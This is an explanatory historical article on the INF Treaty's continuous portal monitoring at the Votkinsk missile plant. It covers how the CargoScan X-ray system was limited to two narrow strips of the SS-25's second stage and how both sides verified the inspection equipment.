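# The CargoScan X-ray dispute at Votkinsk, and how to limit what a verification sensor collects

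## The treaty, the plant and the two missiles that looked alike

In early 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over CargoScan, an American X-ray machine at the gate of a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals. American inspectors wanted to use it to confirm that no missile leaving the plant was of a type that the two countries had banned in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty). The machine had to reveal enough of each missile to identify it but as little else as possible, because the plant was still building a newer missile that the treaty allowed. The same difficulty arises whenever one state wants to check a rival's secret work with a sensor, as in proposals to monitor the data centres that run AI systems.

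### What the treaty banned

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988. Both countries had to destroy all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, along with the launchers and support equipment. They had eighteen months to destroy the missiles with ranges up to 1,000 kilometres and three years for the rest (treaty text, Reagan Library, 1987). A ban on producing and flight-testing such missiles applied as soon as the treaty took effect. That ban matters at Votkinsk because inspectors can't tell whether a factory is making new missiles by watching old ones being destroyed.

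The SS-20 missile prompted most of the negotiating. The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* describes it as mobile, accurate and easy to hide, with three warheads that could hit separate targets and a range of 5,000 kilometres, enough to cover Western Europe and most of Asia. NATO responded in 1979 by offering to negotiate and planning to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the time eliminations ended in May 1991. The US government's International Information Programs counted 654 SS-20s among them.

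American negotiators had spent more than thirty years asking for inspectors on Soviet soil, with little success. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, Joseph Harahan's official history of the American inspection effort, names one precedent, the Stockholm Document of 1986, which let 35 states send four-person teams to observe one another's large military exercises. Only five such inspections took place in 1987. The INF Treaty gave the two superpowers the right to more than 340 inspections in its first full year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls it the first arms control treaty between them to go beyond satellites and other remote sensing to "intrusive" methods.

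On 15 January 1988 Reagan directed the Defense Department to set up the On-Site Inspection Agency. Early estimates were that it would need up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year. Its first director was Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, a Russian speaker who had been army attaché in Moscow. As Harahan describes, the agency both sent inspectors to Soviet sites and escorted Soviet inspectors around American ones, so it was also responsible for what Soviet visitors might see. The director of the FBI chose one of the agency's three deputy directors, whose field was counterintelligence.

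### Two missiles from one assembly line

The Votkinsk Machine Building Plant had assembled three types of missile that the treaty now banned, the SS-12, the SS-20 and the SS-23. It would continue to assemble the SS-25, an intercontinental missile whose range put it outside the treaty. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the SS-25 left the plant by rail in a launch canister, a sealed tube used for both shipping and firing. Its canister and railcar resembled the SS-20's in size and weight, and the two missiles' first stages were physically similar.

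Soviet negotiators had declared this likeness during the talks, and the treaty allowed it. Article VI, in the Reagan Library text, let each side produce a permitted missile with one stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned missile, provided it produced no other such stage. The SS-25's first stage was the one allowed, so its second stage had to differ outwardly from the SS-20's. Inspectors therefore had good reason to check the second stage when trying to tell the missiles apart.

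The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed slightly in length. The Federation of American Scientists page gives 2.87 metres for the SS-20's and 3.07 for the SS-25's, a gap of 20 centimetres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* records that when inspectors measured missiles elsewhere under the treaty, the two governments accepted any result within 3 percent of the declared figure, or about 9 centimetres on a stage of this size. Even with an error that large, an instrument that could find both ends of the stage could have told the two missiles apart.

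The figure of 2.87 metres for the SS-20's second stage differs from the one in the treaty's own technical data. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base*, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, lists the stage at 4.60 metres and the whole missile at 16.49. The shorter figure probably covers only the straight-sided part of the stage and leaves out its curved ends. The Federation's text of the 1989 agreement describes the corresponding SS-25 figure, 3.07 metres, as a "cylindrical length". If the SS-20 figure is the same kind of measurement, the two can be compared, and 2.87 metres does not contradict the data table.

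An inspector beside the track would see none of this, only a closed railcar with a closed tube in it. An SS-20 canister was 19.32 metres long and 2.14 metres across. In May 1988, Soviet negotiators had removed one possible source of confusion with an assurance, which the U.S. Department of State reproduces, that no shipment would leave the plant if its dimensions fell between those of a bare SS-20 without its front section and those of an SS-20 canister. The assurance did not cover loads as large as a canister, which included every SS-25.

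During the treaty talks in Geneva, Soviet negotiators proposed that American inspectors at Votkinsk have the right to weigh, measure and image railcars large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile. Both sides had accepted that principle since the talks, and the later dispute was about how the CargoScan X-ray machine produced its images and when it was ready to start operating.

### A post outside the gate

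The treaty called the arrangement continuous monitoring, but inspectors usually called it portal monitoring. They worked outside the plant's gate and along its fence, checking everything that came out. Each side could keep up to 30 resident inspectors at one site, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant.

That last rule considerably limited what the inspectors could learn, even before anyone had written a specification for a sensor. Under the treaty, they had to determine whether banned missiles were leaving Votkinsk, which they could do at the gate. Inspectors on the factory floor could have done this too, but they would also have learned how the Soviet Union built its missiles.

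The plant's layout helped the inspectors, because the only exits were one rail line and one road. The American compound covered about two and a half acres, 50 yards in front of the main gate, and the perimeter ran for 4.7 kilometres, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Colonel Douglas Englund arrived with the first team of 24 inspectors on 2 July 1988 and started patrols that day. By mid-September, employees of an American contractor, the Hughes Technical Services Company, filled 23 of the 30 places, led by a small group of officers and treaty specialists from the agency.

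Both countries would also lose the right to monitor the other's plant if, after the treaty's second year, neither assembled a missile with a lookalike stage for twelve months in a row. The right would return if such assembly resumed. In practice, the American post at Votkinsk and its Soviet counterpart in Utah both depended on continued SS-25 production.

### Magna, and the price of asking

Because the United States had no plant like Votkinsk, the treaty called for a substitute that had formerly produced banned missiles, and the two sides agreed on Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah, about 15 miles west of Salt Lake City. From 1982 to 1987 the plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, the American ballistic missile that the treaty abolished. It belonged to a private company and still made rocket motors, and 400 to 500 trucks and other vehicles passed in and out of the fenced area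 each week. The agency and the company put a nine-foot double fence around its 185 acres. Soviet inspectors reached Utah the same day Englund's team reached Votkinsk, and postponed their first shift until 5 July out of regard for the American holiday.

So whatever one side demanded, the other could demand too. The treaty authorised the same equipment for both posts, including an imaging system and scales. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the Soviet side chose not to install an imager at Magna but reserved its right to one, while the Americans chose to do without scales at Votkinsk. In December 1989 the two governments signed a Memorandum of Agreement on the equipment and procedures for INF inspections, which set out how the Soviet side could use that right. At Magna, Soviet inspectors could look at and measure every departing missile stage above a set size, but not X-ray it.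 Either side could cancel this arrangement, and the Soviet Union could then install its own imager at the Hercules gate. It would first have to describe, among other things, the design features that would stop the machine from imaging any part of a missile that the two sides had excluded.

An American official drafting rules for CargoScan therefore had to ask whether the United States could accept the same rules in Utah. The Soviet side had more to lose from a clear X-ray image, because complete SS-25s left Votkinsk in their canisters. Magna shipped motors, which the Americans were willing to let Soviet inspectors look at directly.

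Reciprocity also governed daily life at the two posts. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials at Votkinsk brought up the treatment of their colleagues at Magna so often that Englund and Colonel George Connell, who alternated as American site commander, regularly flew to Utah on their trips home to see for themselves.

### What each side feared

American officials feared that an SS-20 might leave Votkinsk inside an SS-25 canister. The production line, railcar and canister were all in legitimate use, so such a shipment would look like any other from the outside. The inspectors therefore took a hard line on evidence. Connell told a reporter that he was "paid to be skeptical" and that the Soviets had to prove that a suspect item was innocent.

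The Soviets worried about espionage. The SS-25 was among their most modern missiles, and the treaty did not limit it, so the Americans had no right to study its design. The rules that Soviet negotiators obtained reflect this concern. Under the Federation of American Scientists text of the 1989 agreement, any inspection equipment that could "perform functions unconnected with the inspection requirements" had to leave the country, even if nobody had used it that way. Perimeter patrols could use their radios on only one agreed frequency, and Soviet escorts could examine the radios at any time.

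Americans had the same worry about Magna. All Hercules employees and senior managers received security training before the inspectors arrived. Lajoie told the local press that escorts would accompany the inspectors everywhere "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more."

A wider, sharper image would make a hidden SS-20 easier to detect but would also increase the risk of espionage. The two governments could negotiate this tradeoff in the Special Verification Commission, which Article XIII of the treaty created to settle questions of compliance and agree on improvements. The commission also decided what equipment inspectors could use and how. Either side could call a meeting. The delegations met in Geneva, with their heads taking turns in the chair, and according to the Federation of American Scientists they worked in confidence but could publish the results. The treaty named no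 outside arbiter, so a question stayed open until both sides accepted an answer.

Inspectors worked under provisional procedures for the first eighteen months, until the commission's two chief delegates signed the Memorandum of Agreement. CargoScan took even longer. It was not working when the treaty's first year ended, and according to the Federation of American Scientists account, the United States would not consider its monitoring at Votkinsk fully operational until CargoScan worked.

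The main dates up to the dispute are as follows.

- 8 December 1987: Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty.
- 1 June 1988: The treaty takes effect, and the Special Verification Commission holds its first meeting five days later.
- 2 July 1988: Resident inspectors arrive at Votkinsk and in Utah.
- 10 June 1989: The Americans at Votkinsk open their permanent quarters, with CargoScan not yet in operation.
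- 21 December 1989: The two governments sign the Memorandum of Agreement.
- February to the end of March 1990: The two sides dispute whether CargoScan is ready for use.

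## How a vehicle was checked at the Votkinsk gate

American inspectors at Votkinsk put departing vehicles through a series of checks, each of which applied to fewer vehicles than the one before and revealed more about the cargo. A short truck could leave after a quick measurement. For a railcar carrying a missile, inspectors used a tape measure, an X-ray machine and, a few times a year, a flashlight.

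Most of these rights came from the treaty signed in December 1987, and inspectors could use them from July 1988, 30 days after the treaty took effect. Article XI(6), in the U.S. State Department's *INF Treaty* (1987), allowed each side "to inspect by means of continuous monitoring" the portals of a plant where the other assembled missiles with a lookalike stage. Section IX of the treaty's Inspection Protocol let inspectors at these portals weigh and measure vehicles, look inside the large ones, image the contents of missile canisters and look directly into a few canisters. The protocol left out many working details, such as how much warning the inspectors would get. The two governments signed an Agreed Statement on procedures at Votkinsk in December 1988 and set out the whole sequence in the Memorandum of Agreement a year later.

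### The fence and the short vehicles

To prevent missiles from leaving unchecked by another route, the protocol required the Soviet side to maintain an agreed perimeter and send every vehicle that could hold a banned missile through a single portal. Aircraft could land inside the perimeter only in an emergency, and the Soviet side had to notify the inspectors first.

*Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, another part of the official history, describes round-the-clock shifts with a duty officer and three inspectors at the portal. The Americans worked in pairs, and Soviet escorts and linguists attended every measurement. Under the 1989 agreement, according to the Federation of American Scientists text, inspectors had to announce each fence patrol in advance and could use it only to check whether the fence was intact, whether the Soviet side had altered it without agreement, and whether anyone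 had moved or tried to move something over or through it.

Inspectors measured every vehicle that left. They did this by hand until they installed an infrared profiler, a set of infrared lights and sensors along both sides of the road and the railway. Vehicles passed it at no more than 10 kilometres an hour, and a computer recorded their dimensions. The inspectors also operated the traffic lights and barrier arms, which let only one road vehicle at a time into the monitoring area.

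Any railcar shorter than 14.00 metres could then leave without further checks, as could any truck whose cargo section was shorter than that. At the Geneva talks in May 1988, the two sides had agreed to treat 14.00 metres as the length of an SS-20 without its front section, which held the warheads. The Americans accepted at the time that they would not inspect any shipment smaller than an SS-20 canister, and relied on the Soviet assurance that nothing between 14.00 metres and the size of the canister would leave. By December 1989 they had the right to look inside every vehicle 14.00 metres or longer, so they could check that assurance themselves.

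This threshold suited whole missiles, but either stage of an SS-20 would have fitted into a shorter vehicle by itself, and the treaty banned the production of stages too. The negotiators may have accepted this gap because the SS-20 travelled assembled in its canister, and the treaty counted a missile by its longest stage only if its owner moved it in separate stages. The threshold at Magna, which shipped rocket motors, was much lower, at 3.25 metres long and 1.02 metres across.

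### The declaration

Under the protocol, any shipment large and heavy enough to contain a banned missile "shall be declared by the inspected Party to the inspection team" before it reached the gate. The 1989 agreement required 30 minutes' notice for every vehicle 14.00 metres or longer. Soviet officials had to give the expected arrival time and state whether the vehicle contained a missile at least as large and as heavy as an SS-20, but they did not have to name the type. The Soviet Union could no longer build SS-20s, so any declared missile should have been an SS-25, and the inspectors had to check whether it was.

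If the officials said no, inspectors could look inside the vehicle. If they found a container or covered object big enough to hold a missile, the protocol made it "the responsibility of the inspected Party to demonstrate" that there was no missile inside. The Soviet side could choose to hold this inspection in a heated building beside the track. If the officials said yes, the inspectors moved on to checking the canister.

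Hiding an SS-20 in a vehicle declared free of missiles would have achieved little, because inspectors would have seen the canister as soon as they looked inside. A better way to cheat would have been to declare the missile but claim it was an SS-25, so the most revealing checks applied to declared missiles.

The agreement made one exception, for when Soviet crews needed to take a railcar out through the portal just to turn it around. They could do so without an inspection if they gave 30 minutes' notice, removed no cargo and let two inspectors stay with the car until it was back inside.

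The declarations also gave the Americans information about a missile that the treaty did not limit. Within three days of the end of each month, the American team leader had to report to the Soviet escorts how many vehicles declared to contain such a missile had left. This was in effect a count of the SS-25s leaving Votkinsk, which the Americans would have had even without an X-ray machine.

### Why the inspectors did not weigh vehicles

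The 1987 protocol allowed inspectors to weigh vehicles as well as measure them. Weighing would have protected some cargo from inspection, because a vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile but too light to be carrying one "shall not be subject to further inspection". In December 1989 the two sides agreed to stop using weight as a test at Votkinsk. In exchange, the Soviet side would open every railcar at least 14.00 metres long and every truck with a cargo section of at least that length.

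The agreement does not give reasons for this trade, but the advantage for the Americans is fairly clear. The two missiles weighed about the same in their canisters, so scales could only have ruled out vehicles too light to hold either one, and inspectors could also rule those out by looking inside. The two governments had not yet agreed on a design for rail scales, and opening the vehicles made that unnecessary.

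The Soviet side gave up some privacy over long, light cargo at Votkinsk, but its inspectors got the same arrangement at Magna. Either government could end the arrangement at either site with six months' notice. Weight would then become a test again, if the two sides had agreed on the scales and how to use them. A government that wanted fewer of its vehicles opened had a reason to help reach that agreement.

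### The canister, the X-ray and the lid

When a vehicle arrived with a declared missile, the Soviet crew opened the vehicle so that inspectors could look inside and measure the canister's length and diameter. Justin Lifflander, a former inspector, describes inspectors shimmying along the canister inside a six-axle railcar in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015). They could also examine any other large container in the car.

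The next step was the X-ray. The 1987 protocol allowed inspectors to image the contents of any canister declared to hold a missile, with no limit on the number. The 1989 agreement specified the method and limited the image to part of the missile, enough to measure its second stage.

The protocol also allowed inspectors to view missiles inside their canisters "eight times per calendar year". The 1989 agreement defined that year as the twelve months starting on 1 June, the anniversary of the treaty's entry into force. For each viewing, the Soviet side had to open the front end of the canister. Inspectors could then measure the length and diameter of the stages to check that the missile was not an SS-20 and had no more than one lookalike stage.

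The treaty's limit of eight a year applied to opening missile canisters. The Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Upbeat After 1st Year* mistakenly reported that the treaty provided for X-raying eight missiles a year. The two sides instead restricted which area of a missile could be X-rayed, probably because a machine can be set to record only part of it. A person looking into an open canister sees whatever is visible from there, so the simplest way to limit what inspectors learned from openings was to limit how often they looked.

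According to the Federation of American Scientists account, eight openings could still deter cheating because inspectors chose the canisters at random, so Soviet officials could not know which missile the Americans would ask to see. Measuring a stage inside an open canister was harder to arrange. In May 1988 the two governments expected to use an optical or mechanical device, but they still had not chosen the equipment for the SS-25's second stage when they signed the agreement in December 1989.

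### Different equipment at Magna

The two posts had similar rights but used very different equipment. In June 1989 the Los Angeles Times reported 28 American television cameras at Votkinsk and four Soviet ones at Magna. The Americans measured vehicles with an infrared scanner connected to a computer, while the Soviet inspectors used a long black-and-white striped pole. According to the newspaper, one lesson of the first year was that the United States had sometimes used technological "overkill" and that complex instruments had caused delays. Officials added that the equipment might be needed for a later strategic arms treaty.

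The comparison makes the Soviet post sound slightly cruder than the two governments intended. The equipment list in the 1989 agreement included infrared sensors for Magna's two smaller exits. The sensors would automatically compare a vehicle's length and height with set values, and inspectors would then use a measuring rod and a television camera to check any vehicle that exceeded them.

The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* points out that the American inspectors also had a harder job than the Soviet inspectors at Magna, because Votkinsk still made a legal missile that resembled a banned one. The Soviet inspectors could simply look at the larger stages leaving the plant.

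This direct access probably explains why the Soviet side did not install an imaging system. An X-ray would have added little to a check for Pershing II motors. It would also have ended the inspectors' direct access nine months after either side gave notice or once the imager was working, whichever was later.

The Soviet side still had good reason to keep its right to an imager, because the Americans could cancel the direct access too. Soviet inspectors would then have faced closed containers with only eight viewings a year. In 1989 American officials were already speculating that the Soviets would never install an imager.

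### One railcar, step by step

Suppose a closed railcar longer than 14 metres is about to leave Votkinsk with an SS-25 inside, and CargoScan is working. The inspectors learn the following as the railcar goes through the checks.

1. At least 30 minutes before the car arrives, Soviet officials declare that it contains a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20. So far, the inspectors have only the Soviet side's word for this.
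2. The car passes the infrared profiler. The inspectors now know its outside dimensions and whether an SS-20 canister could fit inside. They still don't know what the car contains.
3. The Soviet crew opens the car, and inspectors measure the canister. They now know that the car holds a missile canister of the expected size and no second one. Because the canisters of the two missiles are so similar, this does not tell them which missile is inside.
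4. The crew closes the car and moves it to the X-ray system. The Americans attach it to a cable and pull it past the beam. The image lets them compare the second stage with the known lengths, 3.07 metres for an SS-25 and 2.87 metres for an SS-20. They can now rule out an SS-20.
5. If the inspectors use one of their eight openings, the crew opens the front of the canister. The inspectors can then see for themselves whether the missile has three stages, like an SS-25, or two, like an SS-20. When Lifflander's team did this in March 1990, their flashlights showed three.

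If CargoScan failed and the Americans could not repair it within four hours, the car could leave without the fourth step, the X-ray. It had to wait only if the Soviet side had caused the fault or if the fault resulted from events outside either side's control. Without an image, the inspectors would know the size of the canister but not which missile was in it, unless they used an opening. This was the case for every missile that left the plant until CargoScan began work in 1990.

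## What the X-ray machine was allowed to see

In December 1989 the two governments agreed on an X-ray image that covered only the upper and lower edges of the missile's second stage. An image of the whole missile would have shown at once whether it had two stages or three. With the limited image, inspectors would identify the missile mainly by the length of its second stage, which was 20 centimetres longer in the SS-25 than in the SS-20. Because the agreement fixed both the machine's settings and the image's boundaries, we can work out how clearly this difference would have shown and how much of the SS-25 stayed hidden.

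### How CargoScan made an image

The equipment list in the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) text of the agreement names Bechtel National as the supplier of CargoScan. The X-ray source was a Linatron 3000 from Varian Associates, and American Science and Engineering provided the imaging system. The Linatron is a linear accelerator that fires electrons at a metal target, where they give off X-rays as they slow down.

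The X-rays had energies of up to 9 million electronvolts (MeV), roughly ninety times the maximum in an ordinary hospital X-ray. They had to pass through the walls of the railcar, the canister and up to a metre and a half of solid fuel. But by the agreed table of energies, about six in ten carried less than 0.9 MeV, and fewer than one in 25 carried more than 4 MeV.

The beam was a thin vertical fan. Its full-strength part could be at most 1 centimetre wide where it reached the railcar, and it spread through 28.5 degrees from top to bottom. The source and the detectors stayed fixed while a cable pulled the railcar between them. Thick or dense material let fewer X-rays through, casting a shadow on the detectors, which recorded one narrow slice of the load at a time. The system put these slices side by side to make a picture, much as a flatbed scanner copies a page line by line.

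The Linatron fired 60 pulses a second on a 60-hertz power supply and 50 a second on a 50-hertz one. Each pulse lasted about 4.2 microseconds. The railcar moved less than a thousandth of a millimetre in that time, so its motion did not blur the image. The car's nominal speed was 18 centimetres per second at 60 pulses a second and 15 centimetres per second at 50, so it moved 3 millimetres between pulses in both cases. The system needed three pulses for each pixel.

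The X-ray fan was tall enough to cover a whole canister, so the machine could have imaged the missile from top to bottom if the two sides had allowed it. The source had to stand at least 3 metres from the near wall of a railcar up to 3.1 metres wide, which put the middle of the widest car about 4.55 metres away. At that distance a 28.5-degree fan is 2.3 metres high, and an SS-20 canister was 2.14 metres across.

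The agreement also capped the strength of the beam at 780 rads a minute, measured 1 metre from the source. At the railcar wall, 3 metres away, the beam was about a ninth as strong, and each point on the wall was in it for only about a twentieth of a second. Each point therefore received roughly a tenth of a rad, well below the dose from a typical hospital CT scan. The treaty called such a machine "non-damaging image producing equipment". Limiting the beam's strength also made the images grainier.

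### The two strips

The missile lay on its side in the railcar. The agreement excluded from imaging a horizontal band 139 centimetres high, which extended 69.5 centimetres above and below the missile's nose-to-tail centre line as seen from the X-ray source. The machine could image only the strip between the band and the top of the canister and the strip between the band and the bottom.

The strips were also short. They ran along the 307-centimetre cylinder of the SS-25's second stage, plus 25 centimetres at the end where imaging began and 7 at the other. At 18 centimetres per second, the railcar would cover the full 339 centimetres in about 19 seconds. If the SS-25's canister was as wide as the SS-20's, each strip was about 37 centimetres high. Together they covered about 2.5 square metres, or about 6 percent of the side view of an SS-20 canister.

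The extra length at each end allowed for uncertainty about where the missile lay inside the railcar. It also kept the ends of the stage away from the edges of the picture, where the two sides expected poor image quality.

These boundaries protected the Americans as well as the Soviets. Under the Federation of American Scientists text, the Soviet side had to ensure that inspectors received an image of the entire agreed length. If part of the agreed area was missing, the inspectors could pull the railcar back and scan it again. Without that guarantee, the Soviet side could have met the limit with an image too small for the inspectors to measure anything.

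### Why four points were enough

The casing of the second stage was a cylinder with a curved section at each end. In side view, its top and bottom edges ran straight for 307 centimetres and then curved in towards the centre line. The upper 69.5-centimetre line lay just inside the top edge, so each curved end crossed it once. Each end also crossed the lower line once, and the agreement required the image to show all four crossing points.

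The distance between the two crossings on one line equals the length of the cylinder plus a small allowance for the curved ends. That allowance should be the same for every SS-25. If the cylinder is 20 centimetres shorter and the ends have the same shape, the crossings are 20 centimetres closer together. Inspectors could therefore measure the stage's length without seeing its middle.

The crossings are also easier to find than the ends of the cylinder, because the straight edge turns into the curve very gradually. *RT-2PM Topol (SS-25)*, a missile reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the second-stage diameter as 1.55 metres. Suppose the casing had that diameter and each end was half an ellipse, half as deep as the casing's radius, which is a common shape for pressure vessels. Five centimetres past the end of the cylinder, the edge would have dropped by only 6.5 millimetres,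 less than one pixel. It would reach the 69.5-centimetre line about 17 centimetres past the end, at a slope of about 45 degrees, so an inspector could mark that point to within a pixel or two.

The real casing must have differed from this example, because the image extended only 7 centimetres past the cylinder at one end and would have missed a crossing 17 centimetres out. It was probably narrower than 1.55 metres or had flatter ends. CSIS gives the diameter of the SS-25's first stage as 1.6 metres, while the treaty's data table, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, lists 1.79 metres for the SS-20's. The two first stages were supposed to be physically similar, so this discrepancy is another reason to treat the CSIS dimensions as approximate.

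One strip would have been enough to measure length, but two made the measurement more reliable. If the missile sat slightly high in the railcar, the crossings would be farther apart on the upper line and closer together on the lower one. Averaging the two distances would largely cancel the error.

The second strip also let inspectors measure the stage's diameter, which CargoScan was supposed to do according to the official history on the FAS site. They could add the parts of the casing visible above and below the band to the 139 centimetres in between. The treaty's data table gives the SS-20's second stage a maximum diameter of 1.47 metres, 8 centimetres less than the CSIS figure for the SS-25. If the SS-25's casing was narrower than the CSIS figure, the two diameters were closer and length was the more reliable test.

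Soviet crews marked where on the railcar the beam should turn on and off, so they largely determined which part of the canister appeared in the image. If the canister had held an SS-20, they could have placed the markers around its second stage. The inspectors would then have seen a second stage where they expected one, and would have had to identify it by its dimensions.

### How large the difference would look

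Twenty centimetres is a large distance for this kind of machine. The number of pixels in that distance depends on the railcar's speed, because the system combined three pulses into each pixel however far the car had moved. The agreement allowed the speed to vary by 20 percent in either direction. The table uses the speeds for 60-hertz power; the speeds for 50-hertz power give the same pixel lengths.

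| Railcar speed | Length covered by one pixel | Pixels in 20 centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| 14.4 cm per second (slowest allowed) | 7.2 mm | 28 |
| 18 cm per second (nominal) | 9.0 mm | 22 |
| 21.6 cm per second (fastest allowed) | 10.8 mm | 19 |

Even at the fastest speed, an error of several pixels at each end would not have hidden the difference. The beam's width could blur an edge across more than one pixel, but that still leaves a good margin.

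One of the agreed figures does not fit the others. The Federation of American Scientists text gives a nominal resolution of 7.2 millimetres per pixel, but at the nominal speed the railcar moves 9 millimetres in three pulses. It moves 7.2 millimetres only at the slowest speed allowed, so the negotiators may have listed the best resolution the machine could achieve. The figure may instead be the height of a pixel, which depends on the size and spacing of the detectors, not on the railcar's speed. A height of about 7 millimetres is plausible, because a later scanner at Tomsk Polytechnic University, with a source of 4 to 9 MeV, used 864 detectors measuring 5 by 6 by 35 millimetres. The figure could also be a copying error, since the online text contains several. None of these explanations would change the result of the test.

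An error about the railcar's speed would have mattered more. The SS-25's second stage was only 7 percent longer than the SS-20's, so the permitted variation in speed was larger than the difference the inspectors were looking for. If a car moved at 16.8 centimetres per second instead of an assumed 18, an SS-20's second stage would fill about 341 columns of pixels, the same number as an SS-25's at 18. To avoid this mistake, the inspectors needed to know the actual speed or have an object of known length in the image. Knowing the speed was fairly easy because the Americans controlled the cable.

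The agreement limited the sharpness of the imager that the Soviet Union could have installed at Magna, requiring a resolution "not better than 10.0 millimeters". CargoScan's 7.2 millimetres, by contrast, was only a nominal value. A 10-millimetre pixel would still have been small enough to measure a 20-centimetre difference.

### What a full image could have revealed

A blurrier image of the whole missile would have protected the SS-25 poorly, though it would have been a simpler compromise than two strips. A solid-fuel stage is a casing packed with propellant, usually with a hollow channel through the middle. The fuel burns outwards from the channel's surface, so the channel's shape largely determines how the thrust rises and falls during flight. Channels in a stage this size can be tens of centimetres wide, so an image sharp enough to measure a 20-centimetre difference in length could also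 show the channel.

An analyst with a full image could also have measured all three stages and estimated how much fuel each held. These figures, together with the missile's weight, would have helped in calculating its performance. The image would also have shown how the stages were joined and separated, and the size and arrangement of the warhead section at the front.

The nozzles would also have been of interest, because a full image might have shown the pipes and valves used for steering. According to a guide to Russian missiles on the FAS site, the SS-25's second and third stages steered by injecting gas into the widening part of the nozzle. The guide also describes all three stages as made of composite materials, which generally block X-rays less than steel does, so the casings would have hidden little of what was inside.

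Even a full image from CargoScan would have left some things unclear. An X-ray shadow combines everything along the beam's path, so a thin piece of dense metal can look the same as a thicker piece of something lighter. Scanners that use several X-ray energies can distinguish materials by density and atomic number, as the Tomsk Polytechnic University machine did. The agreement ruled out that method because it limited CargoScan to a single energy spectrum and required every pulse to stay within 20 percent of it. Most cracks and thin layers of insulation would have been too small to see with pixels of 7 to 9 millimetres.

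The strips excluded the most valuable of these details. Every X-ray used in the image passed at least about 69 centimetres from the missile's centre line. If the casing was 1.55 metres across, the image showed only the outer 8 centimetres of the stage at the top and bottom, and less if the casing was narrower. The central channel was out of view, except perhaps for any slots that extended almost to the casing.

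The limit on length hid the other two stages and the warhead section. The excluded band alone would have hidden the third stage, which has a diameter of 1.34 metres according to CSIS and would have fitted entirely between the two lines. The first stage was wider, and its edges would have shown if the image had continued along the missile.

The Americans still learned more than the length of one stage. Near the inner edge of each strip, the X-rays passed through the casing and probably some of the fuel behind it, so the shading contained some information about both. The image also included the canister wall, the gap around the missile and any supports in it. In the extra 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other, inspectors might have seen the edges of the structures joining the second stage to its neighbours. A Soviet designer would have preferred to keep these details private, but they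 revealed far less about the missile's performance than the fuel channel would have.

The same technology could image whole loads when unrestricted. *Design and implementation of three-month intensive cargo inspection test* (Volberding, Reiter and Khan, 1995) describes a scanner at the Port of Tacoma, Washington, as a direct descendant of the Votkinsk system. Its operators inspected 2,676 cargoes in three months. At Votkinsk, keeping the rest of the SS-25 out of the image depended on the height of the detectors, the timing of the beam and any shield the Soviet side put in its path.

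## How both sides checked that the limits were kept

Americans operated CargoScan, so Soviet officials needed to confirm for themselves that each scan stayed within the two agreed strips. The Memorandum of Agreement gave them checks at every stage, from the machine's arrival in the country to the printing of each image. Some of these checks also protected the Americans, who had to be sure that nobody had tampered with their equipment or kept part of the permitted area out of the image.

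Few of these rules existed when the inspectors arrived in 1988. Former inspector Scott Ritter recalls in *Sometimes Humanity Gets it Right* (2022) that negotiators had left the inspectors and the plant's officials to work them out together.

### Checks on the equipment before use

Under the 1987 protocol, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet escorts examined all inspection equipment at the airport where it entered the country, with the inspectors present. They looked for anything that could "perform functions unconnected with the inspection requirements" of the treaty, which would have included a hidden radio receiver. Approved equipment stored at the airport stayed in a room that neither side could open alone.

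The 1989 agreement added a longer procedure for the large shipments that went to the portal posts. At least ten days before a delivery, the American embassy in Moscow had to give the Soviet government an inventory that matched every item to an entry on the agreed equipment list and showed where each major item would go. Soviet officials could examine the cargo at the airport or at Votkinsk. If they examined it at the airport, both sides then sealed it and checked the seals together when it reached the plant. The Americans could install or use the equipment only after both sides had signed a joint inventory.

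The Soviet seal made it hard for the Americans to add a device after the examination, and the American seal made it hard for the Soviets to tamper with the equipment on the way. American officials made similar checks at the airport in Utah in 1988, when they inspected the prefabricated buildings for the Soviet monitoring post, according to the FAS history.

An inventory could show that the right boxes had arrived, but it could reveal much less about what the electronics inside could do. The equipment list gave model numbers for most of the computers in the inspectors' data centre, down to individual circuit boards. It described CargoScan's own computers only as "data processing equipment" and gave no figure for their storage capacity.

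Manuals filled part of this gap. The Americans had to hand over the installation drawings and manuals, as well as the instructions for operating and repairing the machine, and discuss them with Soviet officials before starting the work they described. This rule covered only documents that the inspectors would use at Votkinsk, so it excluded any design papers that stayed with the manufacturers.

Soviet engineers could watch CargoScan during installation, testing and operation, but the protocol barred them from interfering with it. They had more freedom with the portable neutron detectors that American inspectors used at missile bases. The Federation of American Scientists text of the agreement required the Americans to bring three. Soviet officials chose one to buy and had thirty days to decide whether to allow the others, which they could also partly dismantle. Since the Americans could not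 know which detector the Soviets would take away, altering any of them was risky. This method would have been hard to apply to CargoScan, because it filled a building and Votkinsk had only one CargoScan system.

The removal clause required any equipment capable of functions unconnected with the inspections to be removed from the country. It continued to apply at Votkinsk during installation, testing and use.

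Read literally, this clause could have ruled out CargoScan itself, because its beam was tall enough to image a whole missile. The two governments can't have meant that, since they approved the machine by name in the same agreement. But they did not say how to judge which extra capabilities were acceptable, or who would judge. The rule for items inspectors carried in by hand was clearer. If the American team leader could not persuade the Soviet escorts that an item was legitimate, it did not go to the site, and the leaders on both sides sent their written views to their superiors.

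### Settings before each scan

The Americans had to tell Soviet officials before switching on the X-ray source, even for a test, so they could not secretly image a railcar standing near the machine. Soviet officials could use their own instruments to confirm when the source went on and off.

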